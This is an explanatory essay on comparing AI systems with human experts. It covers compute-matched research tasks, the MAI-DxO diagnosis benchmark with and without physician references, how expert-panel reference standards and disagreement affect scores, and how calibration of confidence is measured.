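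Jaffe and Sherburn ran each model six times on each task and combined the multipliers with a geometric mean, so that reciprocal ratios cancel out. Multipliers of 4 on one task and 0.25 on another average to 1. Their arithmetic mean would be about 2.1, which would make the model look better than the expert.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.30 (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half the experts' compute to do equally well. The interval is entirely above 1, the value at which model and experts are equal, but it is wide, mainly because results varied greatly between the eight tasks. Another Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, had a multiplier of 1.68 on the seven tasks it did not refuse, but its interval was 0.76 to 3.81, so it is unclear whether it beat the experts.

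The figure of 2.3 is also an indirect measure. A model that overtakes the experts gets credit for how soon it passed their best score, but not for how much it improved afterwards. To reduce this problem, Jaffe and Sherburn compared the newest models with an earlier one, Claude Opus 5.0, and converted the results into multiples of the expert baseline.

The human baseline was harder to beat because it counted only the best expert's attempt on each task, while the model's figure averaged all six of its runs. However, 24 experts over eight tasks is only three per task, and the best of three is a much lower bar than the best of ten. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that baseline experts with a different level of skill could change the multipliers.

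The comparison could also have equalised spending instead of compute. An expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average, nearly all of it salary at $119 an hour, which implies roughly 75 hours of paid work. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, so for the price of one expert's attempt, the model could have made about 30 attempts and submitted the best.

The conditions may have suited the models in another respect, since every task came with a quick and reliable score, which researchers at the frontier of a field rarely have. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop was not statistically significant, and no expert attempted the harder version, so nobody knows whether their performance would have fallen as much.

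### Books, time and colleagues

The material experts may consult can change a result as much as the choice of experts. Microsoft's diagnosis system, MAI-DxO, is a good example because the company has tested physicians both with and without reference material.

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) describe an early version of the test in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exchanges in which a physician or AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file plays the part of the patient and the laboratory, and reveals only what the physician or system has asked for. This is closer to practice than an exam question that lists all the relevant findings, because much of a diagnostician's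 skill lies in knowing what to ask.

The 21 physicians in that version had a median of 12 years' experience. Microsoft told them not to use search engines, language models or any other online source, because a search might have turned up the original cases and their answers. On the 56 most recent cases, the physicians averaged 19.9 percent correct, and the best reached 41 percent. MAI-DxO reached about 80 percent on the full set in one configuration, and Microsoft reported that it was four times as accurate as the physicians.

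The ban prevented cheating, but it also kept doctors from using resources they would normally use on a baffling case. The version that *Science* published in October 2026 includes physicians who could use such resources. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), physicians found the expected diagnosis in 22 percent of the complex cases without reference material and in 36 percent with textbooks and online references, while MAI-DxO found it in 83 percent. Access to references reduced the system's advantage from nearly four times the physicians' accuracy to 2.3 times. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), a Reuters report from the time of publication, uses the fairer comparison and describes the system as more than twice as accurate as general physicians using textbooks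 and the internet.

The remaining 47-point gap is still very large. Physicians finding the original article online can't explain it, because that would have raised their score. The gap was smaller on a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, where the system scored 80 percent and physicians scored 47 percent.

Time may explain some of the difference. In the 2025 version, Microsoft set no time limit per case but asked the physicians to complete as many as they could during the study. They averaged 36 cases each, spending just under 12 minutes per case. A doctor with a desperately ill patient and no diagnosis would probably spend longer and come back to the problem the next day.

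In practice, a doctor would also consult colleagues. All 21 physicians in the study were generalists, 17 of them in primary care, and they might well refer patients like these to a specialist. Nori and colleagues ask whether such a system should be compared with an individual physician or a whole hospital team. The published study compared it only with individual physicians, although the 2025 system was itself organised like a team. A single language model played five roles, including one that challenged the leading diagnosis, and the most accurate configuration combined the conclusions of several such panels.

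The results therefore support only the claim that the system is much better than a generalist working alone on cases that a journal chose because they were hard and instructive. That comparison may be the relevant one for a rural clinic with no specialist within a day's travel, but it is much less informative for a teaching hospital. The 2025 set also included no healthy patients, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system finds a disease in someone who has none.

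### Fair conditions for unlike contestants

Giving people and machines identical conditions does not always make a comparison fair, because the same condition can handicap one and not affect the other. The psychologist Chaz Firestone proposed three rules for dealing with this in a 2020 article that takes most of its examples from vision.

His first rule is to put human-like limits on machines. An image-recognition program takes in every pixel of a picture, while a person sees sharply only at the centre of their gaze. Changes too fine for the eye to see can therefore fool the program, and people's failure to be fooled may tell us more about eyesight than about how people or programs recognise objects. Microsoft's test follows this rule by making the system ask for each finding. In earlier studies, models were given the whole case at once, so they didn't have to decide what to ask.

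The second rule is to put machine-like limits on humans. A program that sorts images has to choose from a fixed list of labels, even for a picture that looks like static, whereas a person can say that it looks like nothing. Firestone and a colleague showed people pictures of this kind and asked them to guess which label a machine had chosen. People picked the machine's label far more often than chance. What had looked like a difference in perception was partly a difference in the permitted answers. Jaffe and Sherburn similarly required their experts to hand all the coding to an agent.

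When limiting either side can't remove a difference, Firestone's third rule is to adapt the task to each side. A psychologist comparing the memory of rats and pigeons might give the rats a maze and the pigeons a key to peck. Jaffe and Sherburn similarly gave the oldest models a simpler set of actions, because those models could not reliably use tools over long tasks. This rule is the easiest to abuse, because a researcher can keep adapting the tasks until the preferred side wins. That is a good reason for the STREAM criterion that a report describe how the human and AI tests differed.

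The right limits depend on the ability being tested. Researchers who want to know whether a system reasons well about a case should try to cancel out its speed at reading a thousand pages. But if they want to know whether it would be useful in a hospital, that speed is one of its main attractions.

Even a carefully designed comparison can mislead readers who overestimate what people can do. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this mistake anthropofabulation. He first described it in research on animal minds, where scientists tended to compare animals with an idealised picture of human thought instead of with how people perform when tested. Millière and Rathkopf call a related fault in research on language models anthropocentric bias. It includes habitually attributing a model's failures to a lack of competence and dismissing a model's success because it reached the answer in a way that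 people don't.

TasteVal shows how easily AI systems can be judged against an idealised expert. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the tested models' submissions by originality, and none contained a component that was absent from the published literature. The same was true of the experts' submissions, of which 20 percent followed an existing recipe, 72 percent combined known components, and 8 percent modified at least one component. Without the human figures, a reader would probably have compared the models with an imaginary scientist who constantly has new ideas, and seen a striking limitation of AI systems. These results don't show that the models are as inventive as researchers are over a career, because there were only a couple of dozen human attempts and the tasks may have left little room for invention.

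An error rate of 17 percent may be too high for many uses of a diagnostic system, but physicians with textbooks and the internet missed 64 percent of the same kind of case. A hospital can reasonably require a machine to do better than people before relying on it, but it should then say that it is setting a higher standard, not that the machine falls short of human experts.

### Equal conditions or real ones

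A hospital manager might object to equalising the conditions for physicians and AI systems, because she has to choose between her physicians as they work now and a system as its developer sells it. If the system does better because it never tires and can read a whole textbook in seconds, her patients still benefit. On this view, researchers should let both sides work as they normally would and report which does better.

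She is largely right about her own decision. The physicians' score of 36 percent with references is more relevant to her than their 22 percent without, even though the lower score may be a better measure of what they know. But by her argument, a comparison should also reproduce working conditions that most published ones leave out. Physicians in her hospital can examine the patient, consult a specialist and wait to see how an illness develops. Many of them also use AI systems already, so the unaided expert in the Mercor and TasteVal studies is becoming unrealistic. The system would have to deal with patients who forget things and contradict themselves, instead of a language model with a tidy case file.

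A comparison under real conditions doesn't show why one side won. Suppose the system beats the manager's physicians by 20 points. Hiring more staff could help if they lost because they had only 12 minutes per case, but extra time wouldn't help much if they had never heard of the diseases. The result also may not hold at another hospital where physicians have more time or better specialists nearby. Tests with equal conditions are better at separating these causes, which is why Jaffe and Sherburn had to control compute and coding before they could say anything about research taste.

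Researchers can often do both by testing experts under more than one condition, as Microsoft did with reference material. The physicians' gain of 14 points is a rough estimate of how much books and the internet helped them on those cases. Testing further groups with more time or a specialist to call would measure the effect of those as well. Testing under real conditions requires a trial in a hospital. Microsoft plans one with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. EconoTimes reports that patients will interact with MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those that physicians make independently.

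## What does a score mean when experts disagree?

When a hospital compares an AI system's diagnoses with its physicians', someone has to decide who was right where they differ. Exams have an answer key, though it is sometimes wrong. There is no key for whether a faint shadow on a patient's X-ray is a tumour, so researchers often ask a panel of experts. The panel's verdict becomes the reference standard, which is what researchers score answers against when they can't be certain of the truth.

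If three of five experts see a tumour and two do not, a system that gives the same answer as the two is marked wrong, as many competent doctors would be. A score against a panel therefore depends partly on how much its members agreed, and two systems with the same score on different sets of cases may differ greatly in skill.

### Turning opinions into a standard

Suppose three radiologists examine an X-ray, and only one sees a broken rib. Under majority vote, the rib is recorded as intact. Some researchers instead use a rule called maximum sensitivity, which counts a finding as present if any reader reports it, so the rib is recorded as broken. The readers can also discuss the X-ray until they agree, and the one who saw the break may persuade the others. When a panel has only two members and they disagree, a third expert can adjudicate by casting the deciding vote.

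*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) scores an AI agent against the majority vote of three physicians. A physician would have an advantage if her own vote helped to form the standard, so it scores each of the three against the other two, and a fourth physician adjudicates where those two disagree. This precaution is sensible, but it means that the agent and the physicians are judged against slightly different standards.

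Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, tested how much the choice of method matters. They gave 1,100 chest X-rays to two separate panels of three radiologists, who looked for six kinds of abnormality. Each radiologist first read the X-rays alone. Each panel then discussed its disagreements anonymously online, so that senior or forceful members would carry less weight.

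The table shows how well the two panels' verdicts matched under each method, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and an alpha of about 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

| Finding | One reader from each panel | Majority vote | Any reader | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
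| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

The best way to settle a disagreement between radiologists depends on why they disagree. When they disagreed about a fracture, it was usually because some of them had missed it. The others generally accepted the fracture once a colleague pointed it out, so one radiologist who spotted it was a better guide than a majority who hadn't. With fluid in the lungs, they could all see the same faint markings but had different thresholds for calling them abnormal. Discussion helped in those cases, although the panels still agreed poorly.

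Discussion also changed the experts' verdicts. In one panel, the number of films judged positive rose by 8 to 66 percent for five of the findings and fell by 6 percent for fluid in the lungs. An AI system's score on these films could therefore rise or fall even if its answers stayed the same.

Agreement after discussion also doesn't prove that a panel is right. Discussion worked as it should on one film, where most of a panel first saw a normal heart, until the dissenter measured its width against the width of the chest and convinced the others. But on another film, both panels discussed whether a lung had collapsed and reached opposite conclusions.

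### How well should an expert score?

Suppose a panel of five radiologists splits three to two on each of 100 films, and a sixth radiologist, as good as the others, reads the same films. If she tends to judge films as the panel's members do, she will agree with the majority on about 60 of them. The usual scoring treats the majority's reading as correct, so it would count her as wrong on the other 40 or so.

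*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple model of this, in which each answer is the toss of a biased coin and an expert gives the majority answer with probability *p*. Her expected accuracy is then *p*. Researchers estimate *p* from the agreement rate, the share of the panel who gave the majority answer, which is 3/5 or 0.6 here.

The chance that she matches the majority on at least *r* of *N* films is the sum, for every *k* from *r* to *N*, of

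C(*N*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*N* − *k*),

where C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* films out of *N*. With 100 films and *p* at 0.6, her chance of scoring 80 or more is about 0.000016, or one in 60,000. With *p* at 0.9, it is over 0.99. A demand that a system score 80 percent is therefore easy or nearly impossible for a human expert, depending on the films.

Low agreement also makes it hard to tell experts from people who know nothing. Someone who answers yes or no by tossing a fair coin will match the majority half the time, whatever the panel's agreement rate. At *p* = 0.9, the expert scores 40 points higher on average. At *p* = 0.6, her lead is only 10 points, and the coin-tosser will equal or beat her on about 9 percent of tests with 100 films and about 41 percent of tests with 10.

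Adjudication doesn't remove this problem. If two doctors disagree and a third decides between them, the answer key shows one answer, but a different third doctor might have chosen the other. Elangovan and colleagues therefore advise treating the adjudicator's verdict as one more opinion.

### Rare diseases and the F1 score

Accuracy is a poor measure for rare conditions, because a system that tells every patient they are healthy will nearly always be right. Medical researchers therefore often report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are positive according to the reference standard, and recall is the share of positive cases that were flagged. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either one is low.

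If a share *m* of the cases is positive, the coin-toss model gives

expected F1 = 2*mp* / (2*mp* + 1 − *p*).

If an expert with *p* = 0.9 examines 1,000 patients, ten of whom have a disease, she finds nine of the ten and wrongly flags 99 of the 990 healthy patients. Only nine of her 108 positive verdicts are correct, a precision of 0.08. Her F1 score is 0.15, although her accuracy is 90 percent.

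| Chance of giving the majority answer | F1 if half the cases are positive | F1 if 10% are positive | F1 if 1% are positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (a coin toss) | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.15 |

The formula probably underestimates real experts because it assumes that they make mistakes equally often with sick and healthy patients. A doctor who knows that a disease is rare is unlikely to diagnose it in one out of every ten healthy patients. Still, F1 scores from two sets of cases are comparable only if the condition is about equally common in both.

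### The test on chest X-rays

Elangovan and colleagues tested the model on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays from Stanford. Five radiologists had separately read each of its 500 test X-rays, and their majority vote was the standard. Three other radiologists had also read them, which allows a fair comparison with people who had no part in setting the standard. The AI systems were GPT-5.1 and three versions of Gemini, all since superseded.

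The model predicted the three radiologists' accuracy well. On films that had split the panel three to two, they matched the majority 63 percent of the time, and the model predicted 60 percent. On unanimous films they averaged 95 percent, and the model predicted 100. Averaging the agreement rates over all 500 films gives an expected accuracy of 81 percent for enlarged hearts, which is what the radiologists scored.

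A system that scored 81 percent on enlarged hearts would match a typical radiologist. Gemini 3 scored 75 percent, but its F1 score was much closer to the radiologists'.

| Panel's vote on enlarged heart | Films | Positive films | F1, radiologists | F1, Gemini 3 | Accuracy, radiologists | Accuracy, Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 142 | 72 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 66% | 63% |
| 4 to 1 | 196 | 73 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 79% | 72% |
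| 5 to 0 | 162 | 6 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 98% | 91% |
| All films | 500 | 151 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 81% | 75% |

Gemini's F1 score was only 0.02 below the radiologists' across all the films, but 0.35 below on the films on which the panel was unanimous. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that the panel's disagreements made the system's weakness hard to see in the overall score.

The 0.35 gap in F1 makes the difference look larger than it is, because only six of the unanimous films showed an enlarged heart. The published figures imply that Gemini found four of those six and wrongly flagged 13 of the 156 normal hearts. With so few positive films, a small number of false alarms can sharply lower an F1 score. The accuracy gap was seven points on the unanimous films and six points overall, so separating the films by agreement changed it little.

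Their results for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, are better evidence. The panel was unanimous on 345 films, nearly half of them positive. The radiologists were 98 percent accurate on these films, and Gemini was 72 percent accurate. On the 50 films that split the panel three to two, the gap shrank to five points. A test using only contested films would have made Gemini look almost as good as the radiologists at detecting support devices.

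Elangovan and colleagues recommend that researchers report results separately for each agreement rate whenever scores fall below about 80 percent. Researchers should also give the number of experts behind each answer, and the number of cases and share of positives at each agreement rate. The CheXpert figures on enlarged hearts show why the number of cases and share of positives are needed.

This is good advice, and it takes no extra work once several experts have read each case. But the unanimous cases are mostly the easy ones. A hospital that buys a system for help with difficult films learns little from its score on easy ones, though a system that fails on those probably can't be trusted with the rest.

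### Where the coin-toss model breaks down

An expert's judgments of similar films are correlated. Suppose 60 percent of radiologists have a low threshold and call every borderline heart enlarged, while the other 40 percent call every one normal. On 100 borderline films, the usual majority verdict is "enlarged", so a radiologist from the larger group scores 100 and one from the smaller group scores 0. Expected accuracy is still 60 percent, but an expert's chance of scoring at least 80 is 60 percent, compared with one in 60,000 if the expert judged each film independently.

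On the most contested CheXpert films, the three radiologists found 62 percent of the enlarged hearts on average, with a standard deviation of 22 points, so they probably used different thresholds for calling a heart enlarged. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 physician judgments of whether an AI system's answer to a health question met a given criterion. Such differences mattered less there, with consistent differences in leniency between physicians explaining only 2.4 percent of the variation.

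The agreement rate of a small panel can also overstate *p*. If five people answer by tossing fair coins, at least three of them must agree, and the average agreement rate is about 69 percent, but a sixth coin-tosser will match their majority only half the time. The problem is worse with two experts per case, since they either agree completely or have no majority. HealthBench has exactly two physicians' judgments for 94 percent of its cases.

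Agreement among experts is not a strict upper limit on an AI system's score, because the system need not behave like an individual expert. If each expert's judgment is partly noise, a system that has learned from thousands of experts may average out the noise and predict the majority view better than any one of them can. A score above the experts' may therefore show only that the system is good at predicting how most experts will answer.

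On the 76 CheXpert films that split the panel three to two over fluid in the lungs, Gemini 3 agreed with the majority 75 percent of the time, while the radiologists being compared with it agreed 60 percent of the time. But the majority had voted "no" on 49 of those films, so anyone who answered "no" every time, without looking at the films, would have scored 64 percent and also beaten the radiologists.

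*HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence from outside medicine, comparing people with AI models on tasks such as sorting texts by topic or emotion. The models often appeared superhuman on datasets where people agreed little with one another. El Assadi and colleagues suspect that the models had learned quirks in the labels instead of the meaning of the texts. The human participants were experienced in language technology but not experts in the texts' subjects, so the result may not fully apply to doctors.

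In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a jury of AI models that graded diagnoses agreed with the original expert panels more closely than a second human panel did. The second panel's agreement with the original panels on the main diagnosis was only about 0.4 on two standard measures, where 1 is perfect, though these figures are rough because it regraded only 30 cases. If panels of doctors differ this much, closely matching one of them is not clear evidence of good medical judgment.

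### Being right against the majority

The coin-toss model also assumes, like the scoring it is used to criticise, that the majority answer is correct. Voting improves accuracy when each expert is more likely to be right than wrong and they don't all make the same mistakes, but reduces it when each is more likely to be wrong.

If each radiologist has a 40 percent chance of noticing a hairline fracture, at least two of three independent readers will notice it with probability 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³, or about 35 percent. The majority vote therefore misses more of these fractures than a single reader does. If a system found every one, 65 percent of its findings would be marked as false alarms. Under the maximum sensitivity rule, which counts a fracture if any reader reports it, the panel would catch 78 percent. But a single reader who is too quick to report fractures can then add some to the standard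 that aren't there.

Reporting results by level of expert agreement only partly solves the problem. When the system is right and the majority of a split panel is wrong, the case at least appears among the contested ones, where readers know to be careful. But if every expert on the panel misses a fracture, the case is counted as unanimous, and the system's correct answer is scored as the most damning kind of error. A human expert who sees more than her colleagues has the same problem, but she can argue with them. Researchers can give a system a similar chance by having the panel re-examine every case where the system disagreed, without telling them which answer came from the system.

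### What the labels leave out

Disagreement on a panel can come from the way researchers collect opinions, as well as from the patients or the experts. Borgohain and Mariathas compared how often physicians disagreed about answers to different kinds of health questions. The physicians disagreed in 28 percent of cases when the question lacked context or was ambiguously worded. They disagreed in 13.4 percent when medicine itself had no clear answer, almost the same as the 13.2 percent for questions with no uncertainty. Physicians can agree that medicine has no clear answer, but they may interpret a vague question differently. However, these categories explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement.

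In practice, a doctor who lacks information tries to get it. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, show what happens when a reference standard leaves this out. They spent 11 months in the radiology department of a large American hospital, watching its managers, most of them practising radiologists, evaluate five AI tools. The tools read mammograms and breast ultrasounds, estimated children's bone age, outlined brain tumours and picked out urgent chest X-rays. All five had impressive published results but disappointed the managers when the hospital tried them on its own patients.

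To find the reason, the managers asked how the experts behind the labels had reached their verdicts. They learned that the radiologists who read mammograms to evaluate one tool had not seen the patients' earlier images, which the developers had withheld to keep the comparison with the AI fair. But comparing a new mammogram with old ones is so basic to the job that radiologists regard skipping it as malpractice.

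Lebovitz and colleagues distinguish "know-what", the verdict an expert gives, from "know-how", the practices she uses to reach a verdict she can defend. When a radiologist is unsure, she looks at earlier images, orders another kind of scan or asks a colleague. The label records only "malignant" or "benign". A tool trained and tested on such labels can match the experts' verdicts without using any of the practices that make those verdicts safe to act on.

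The hospital judged the five tools by a different standard from the developers', and not always a better one, so the study does not show that the tools were bad. The mammogram tool's published accuracy was measured against biopsies, while the hospital relied mainly on one radiologist's opinion. Some of the hospital's disappointment may therefore have come from its own labels. The managers came to suspect this, and one who was evaluating the bone-age tool admitted, "I have no idea how good we [experts] are."

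The managers took three of the tools further anyway. The tumour-outlining tool made mistakes, but one manager called the department's existing method of measuring tumours "horrible". The chest X-ray tool only moved urgent cases up the queue, and a radiologist would still read every film. The managers needed to know the consequences of an error and what they would do without the tool, and they couldn't learn either from a tool's agreement with a panel.

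### Outcomes instead of opinions

When experts disagree about a diagnosis, the obvious solution is to find out what was wrong with the patient. If a radiologist and a system disagree about a breast lump, a biopsy can often settle it. The system then gets credit for a correct answer even if most experts disagreed with it.

However, doctors mostly biopsy patients whose scans look suspicious, so a cancer that every radiologist overlooked will not appear in the biopsy results. Finding those cancers requires following patients for at least a year, according to one manager at the hospital. In its pilot of the ultrasound tool, the hospital had follow-up results at only three months, and only for some patients. Other questions have no later outcome to check against. For example, radiologists assess a child's bone age against a medical atlas, and they don't all use the same one.

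A biopsy can also leave a diagnosis uncertain, because a pathologist has to interpret it. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists' readings of breast biopsies were concordant only 75 percent of the time, and 48 percent for atypia, a borderline category between normal tissue and cancer. When pathologists looked at the same atypia slides again, they agreed with their own earlier reading just 53 percent of the time. Biopsies are still a much better standard than scans for most tumours, but in borderline cases pathologists disagree about biopsies, as radiologists do about scans.

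### Scoring against the whole spread of opinion

When no outcome is available, researchers can keep all the experts' answers instead of reducing them to one. For example, in *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), two oncologists separately judged how well the evidence supported treatment recommendations in 50 lung cancer cases, and their disagreements stayed in the data without adjudication. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) points out that a two-to-one vote carries different information from a three-to-none vote, and that common accuracy measures have versions that can account for the difference.

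The simplest such measure scores each answer by its share of the votes. If three of five experts say yes, "yes" scores 0.6 and "no" scores 0.4. This seems fair, since a system that sides with the minority loses little, but it doesn't make contested cases any more useful for measuring skill. On a three-to-two split, the best possible answer scores 0.6 and a coin toss averages 0.5, so nearly all the difference between a good system and a bad one still comes from cases where experts agree.

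Medical schools have used a version of this idea for decades. A script concordance test describes a patient, suggests a diagnosis or treatment, and then adds a new fact. The candidate says how much the fact raises or lowers the likelihood that the suggestion is right, usually on a five-point scale. The most popular answer among a panel of experts earns one mark, and other answers earn partial credit in proportion to their popularity. If six of ten experts chose "somewhat more likely" and three chose "no change", then "no change" earns half a mark.

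PCMed Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* reports that McCoy and colleagues built a benchmark of 750 such questions for language models in 2025. According to AusDoc's *AI can't beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test*, overconfidence often made the models do worse than senior residents, who are doctors near the end of their specialist training. Newer models may do better. The result is interesting mainly because models were already passing ordinary medical exams, where each question has one right answer.

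Partial credit suits some disagreements better than others. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) describes specialists who judged AI responses differently because they held different philosophies of treatment. An average of their scores might represent a view that none of them held, so it makes sense to report how a system performs by each school's standards. Whether a rib is broken, however, is a question of fact. If only one radiologist in five sees a fracture, giving the system a fifth of a mark for seeing it too is more generous than giving it nothing, but a second scan would be more useful than a finer scoring method.

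## How well do AI systems and experts know when they may be wrong?

A patient who can't check a diagnosis can ask the doctor how sure she is. He may start treatment if she says 95 percent but want another test first if she says 60. Her answer helps him only if she is right more often when she is more confident. Researchers can test this in the same way for doctors and AI systems, by asking how confident they are in each answer and comparing that with whether the answer was correct.

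Experts and AI systems both have some idea of when they may be wrong, but both tend to be overconfident. Weather forecasters are an exception. AI systems are harder to judge because their confidence can be measured in several ways, and users often see none of the results.

### Same accuracy, different confidence

Suppose three sources each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. The first reports 90 percent confidence in every answer, and the second reports 70 percent. The third reports 90 percent confidence in 60 answers, 54 of which are right, and 40 percent confidence in the other 40, 16 of which are right.

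Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. The first source is overconfident by 20 percentage points, while the second and third are perfectly calibrated. The third was right on 54 of the 60 answers it gave with 90 percent confidence, and on 16 of the 40 it gave with 40 percent confidence. It also has better resolution than the second, meaning that its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The second source's confidence never changes, so it doesn't help in deciding which answers to check. Someone who double-checked only the third source's 40 doubtful answers would find 24 of its 30 mistakes.

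The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers group the answers by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. For resolution they often use AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 means that stated confidence is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

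The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability that an answer is right and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. The first source's score is (70 × 0.1² + 30 × 0.9²)/100, or 0.25.

| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 90% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Always 70% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
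| 90% or 40% | 0 | 0.79 | 0.15 |

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into parts. With overall accuracy *a*,

Brier score = calibration penalty − resolution + *a*(1 − *a*).

The calibration penalty is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy within each group. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy. All three sources start from 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The first source's calibration penalty adds 0.2² = 0.04, and the third source's resolution subtracts 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.06.

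The Brier score also rewards honesty. Suppose a doctor believes that her diagnosis has a chance *p* of being right but states a probability *q*. Her expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

Only the first term depends on what she says, and it is zero when *q* equals *p*. She therefore does best by saying what she believes, and statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. The unsquared gap is not proper, because it rewards exaggeration. If she believes 70 percent and says so, her expected gap is 0.42, but if she claims to be certain, it is only 0.30.

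Expected calibration error (ECE) is not a proper scoring rule. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty with ten answers each, half of them right overall. A method that gave every answer a confidence of 50 percent had a perfect ECE. Another method based confidence only on how hard each question was, so it gave right and wrong answers to the same question equal confidence. It had an ECE of 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83. A good result on all three measures can therefore come from recognising hard questions, which doesn't help someone choose between two answers to the same question.

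Comparing a system with experts by Brier score alone can also mislead, because the score rewards knowing the answer as well as knowing when one may be wrong. A system that gets 95 percent of questions right and always claims to be certain has a Brier score of 0.05. That is three times better than the third source's, even though the system states the same confidence when it is wrong as when it is right.

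The choice of questions also affects how well calibrated a model appears. If a model is 80 percent sure of its answer to each of 1,000 questions and gets 800 right, it is perfectly calibrated on them. If exam writers then keep only the 200 it got wrong, it will be 80 percent confident on the exam and score zero. Humanity's Last Exam selected its questions in much this way, so overconfidence on it is weak evidence of how well calibrated a model would be on unfiltered questions.

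### How to get a confidence out of a model

Researchers can ask a model to state its confidence as a number, as they would ask a person. They can also use the probabilities it gives to every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, they can take the probability of the letter B as the model's confidence in answer B. This works less well for longer answers, because the model may split its probability between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Addison's disease" and "failure of the adrenal glands". One solution is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and use the probability it gives the word "True" as its confidence.

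A third method is to ask a model the same question many times and use the share of matching answers as its confidence. If 17 of 20 answers name the same disease, the confidence is 85 percent. However, a model that makes the same mistake every time will look certain. Researchers can also train a separate program to predict whether a model is right, based on its answers or internal activity. Such a program may be very useful to a hospital, but its success doesn't mean that the model itself can tell a patient when to be careful.

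These methods can give different results for the same model. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI found that the model's token probabilities matched its accuracy closely on a multiple-choice exam before it was further trained as an assistant, but much less closely afterwards. Testing only the finished assistant might therefore underestimate what the model had learned about its own reliability.

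Xia and colleagues tested ten methods of estimating confidence on 11 models, including GPT-4o and others that newer models have since replaced. They reworded the instructions and checked whether the confidence stayed the same when the answer did, then compared the confidence given to different answers to the same question. Most methods passed the first test. Their estimates also held steady when only an answer's phrasing changed, but they often gave similar confidence to answers with different meanings. This is a serious fault because such answers can't usually all be right. Steadiness under rewording is weak evidence of self-knowledge, since a method that always gives 50 percent confidence would also be steady.

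Confidence estimates can be well calibrated on average but much too high for some answers and much too low for others. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, estimated how likely answers by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, were to be correct. They adjusted the estimates so that confidence matched accuracy within each topic, a requirement called multicalibration. Among computer-security answers given 70 to 80 percent confidence, the average confidence was 76.1 percent and the accuracy was 74.7 percent, so the estimates appeared very well calibrated.

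They then split these answers by how the model had reasoned. It was right only 50.0 percent of the time when it had considered several plausible answers, and 90.6 percent of the time otherwise. Its average confidence was about 76 percent in both groups, which was much too high for the first group and too low for the second. (The figures imply that about two in five answers fell into the less accurate group.) Adjusting for features of the reasoning as well as for topic lowered the Brier score by 4.5 to 15 percent on four sets of questions.

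Similarly, a physician who is overconfident about rare diseases and underconfident about common ones may look well calibrated over a whole year. To know when to trust the physician or an AI system, a hospital needs separate results for each kind of patient it treats.

### Forecasters and physicians

Weather forecasters are the standard example of well-calibrated experts. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) compared the rain forecasts of US National Weather Service forecasters with the weather that followed. When the forecasters gave a 30 percent chance of rain, it rained about 30 percent of the time, and their other probabilities were about as reliable.

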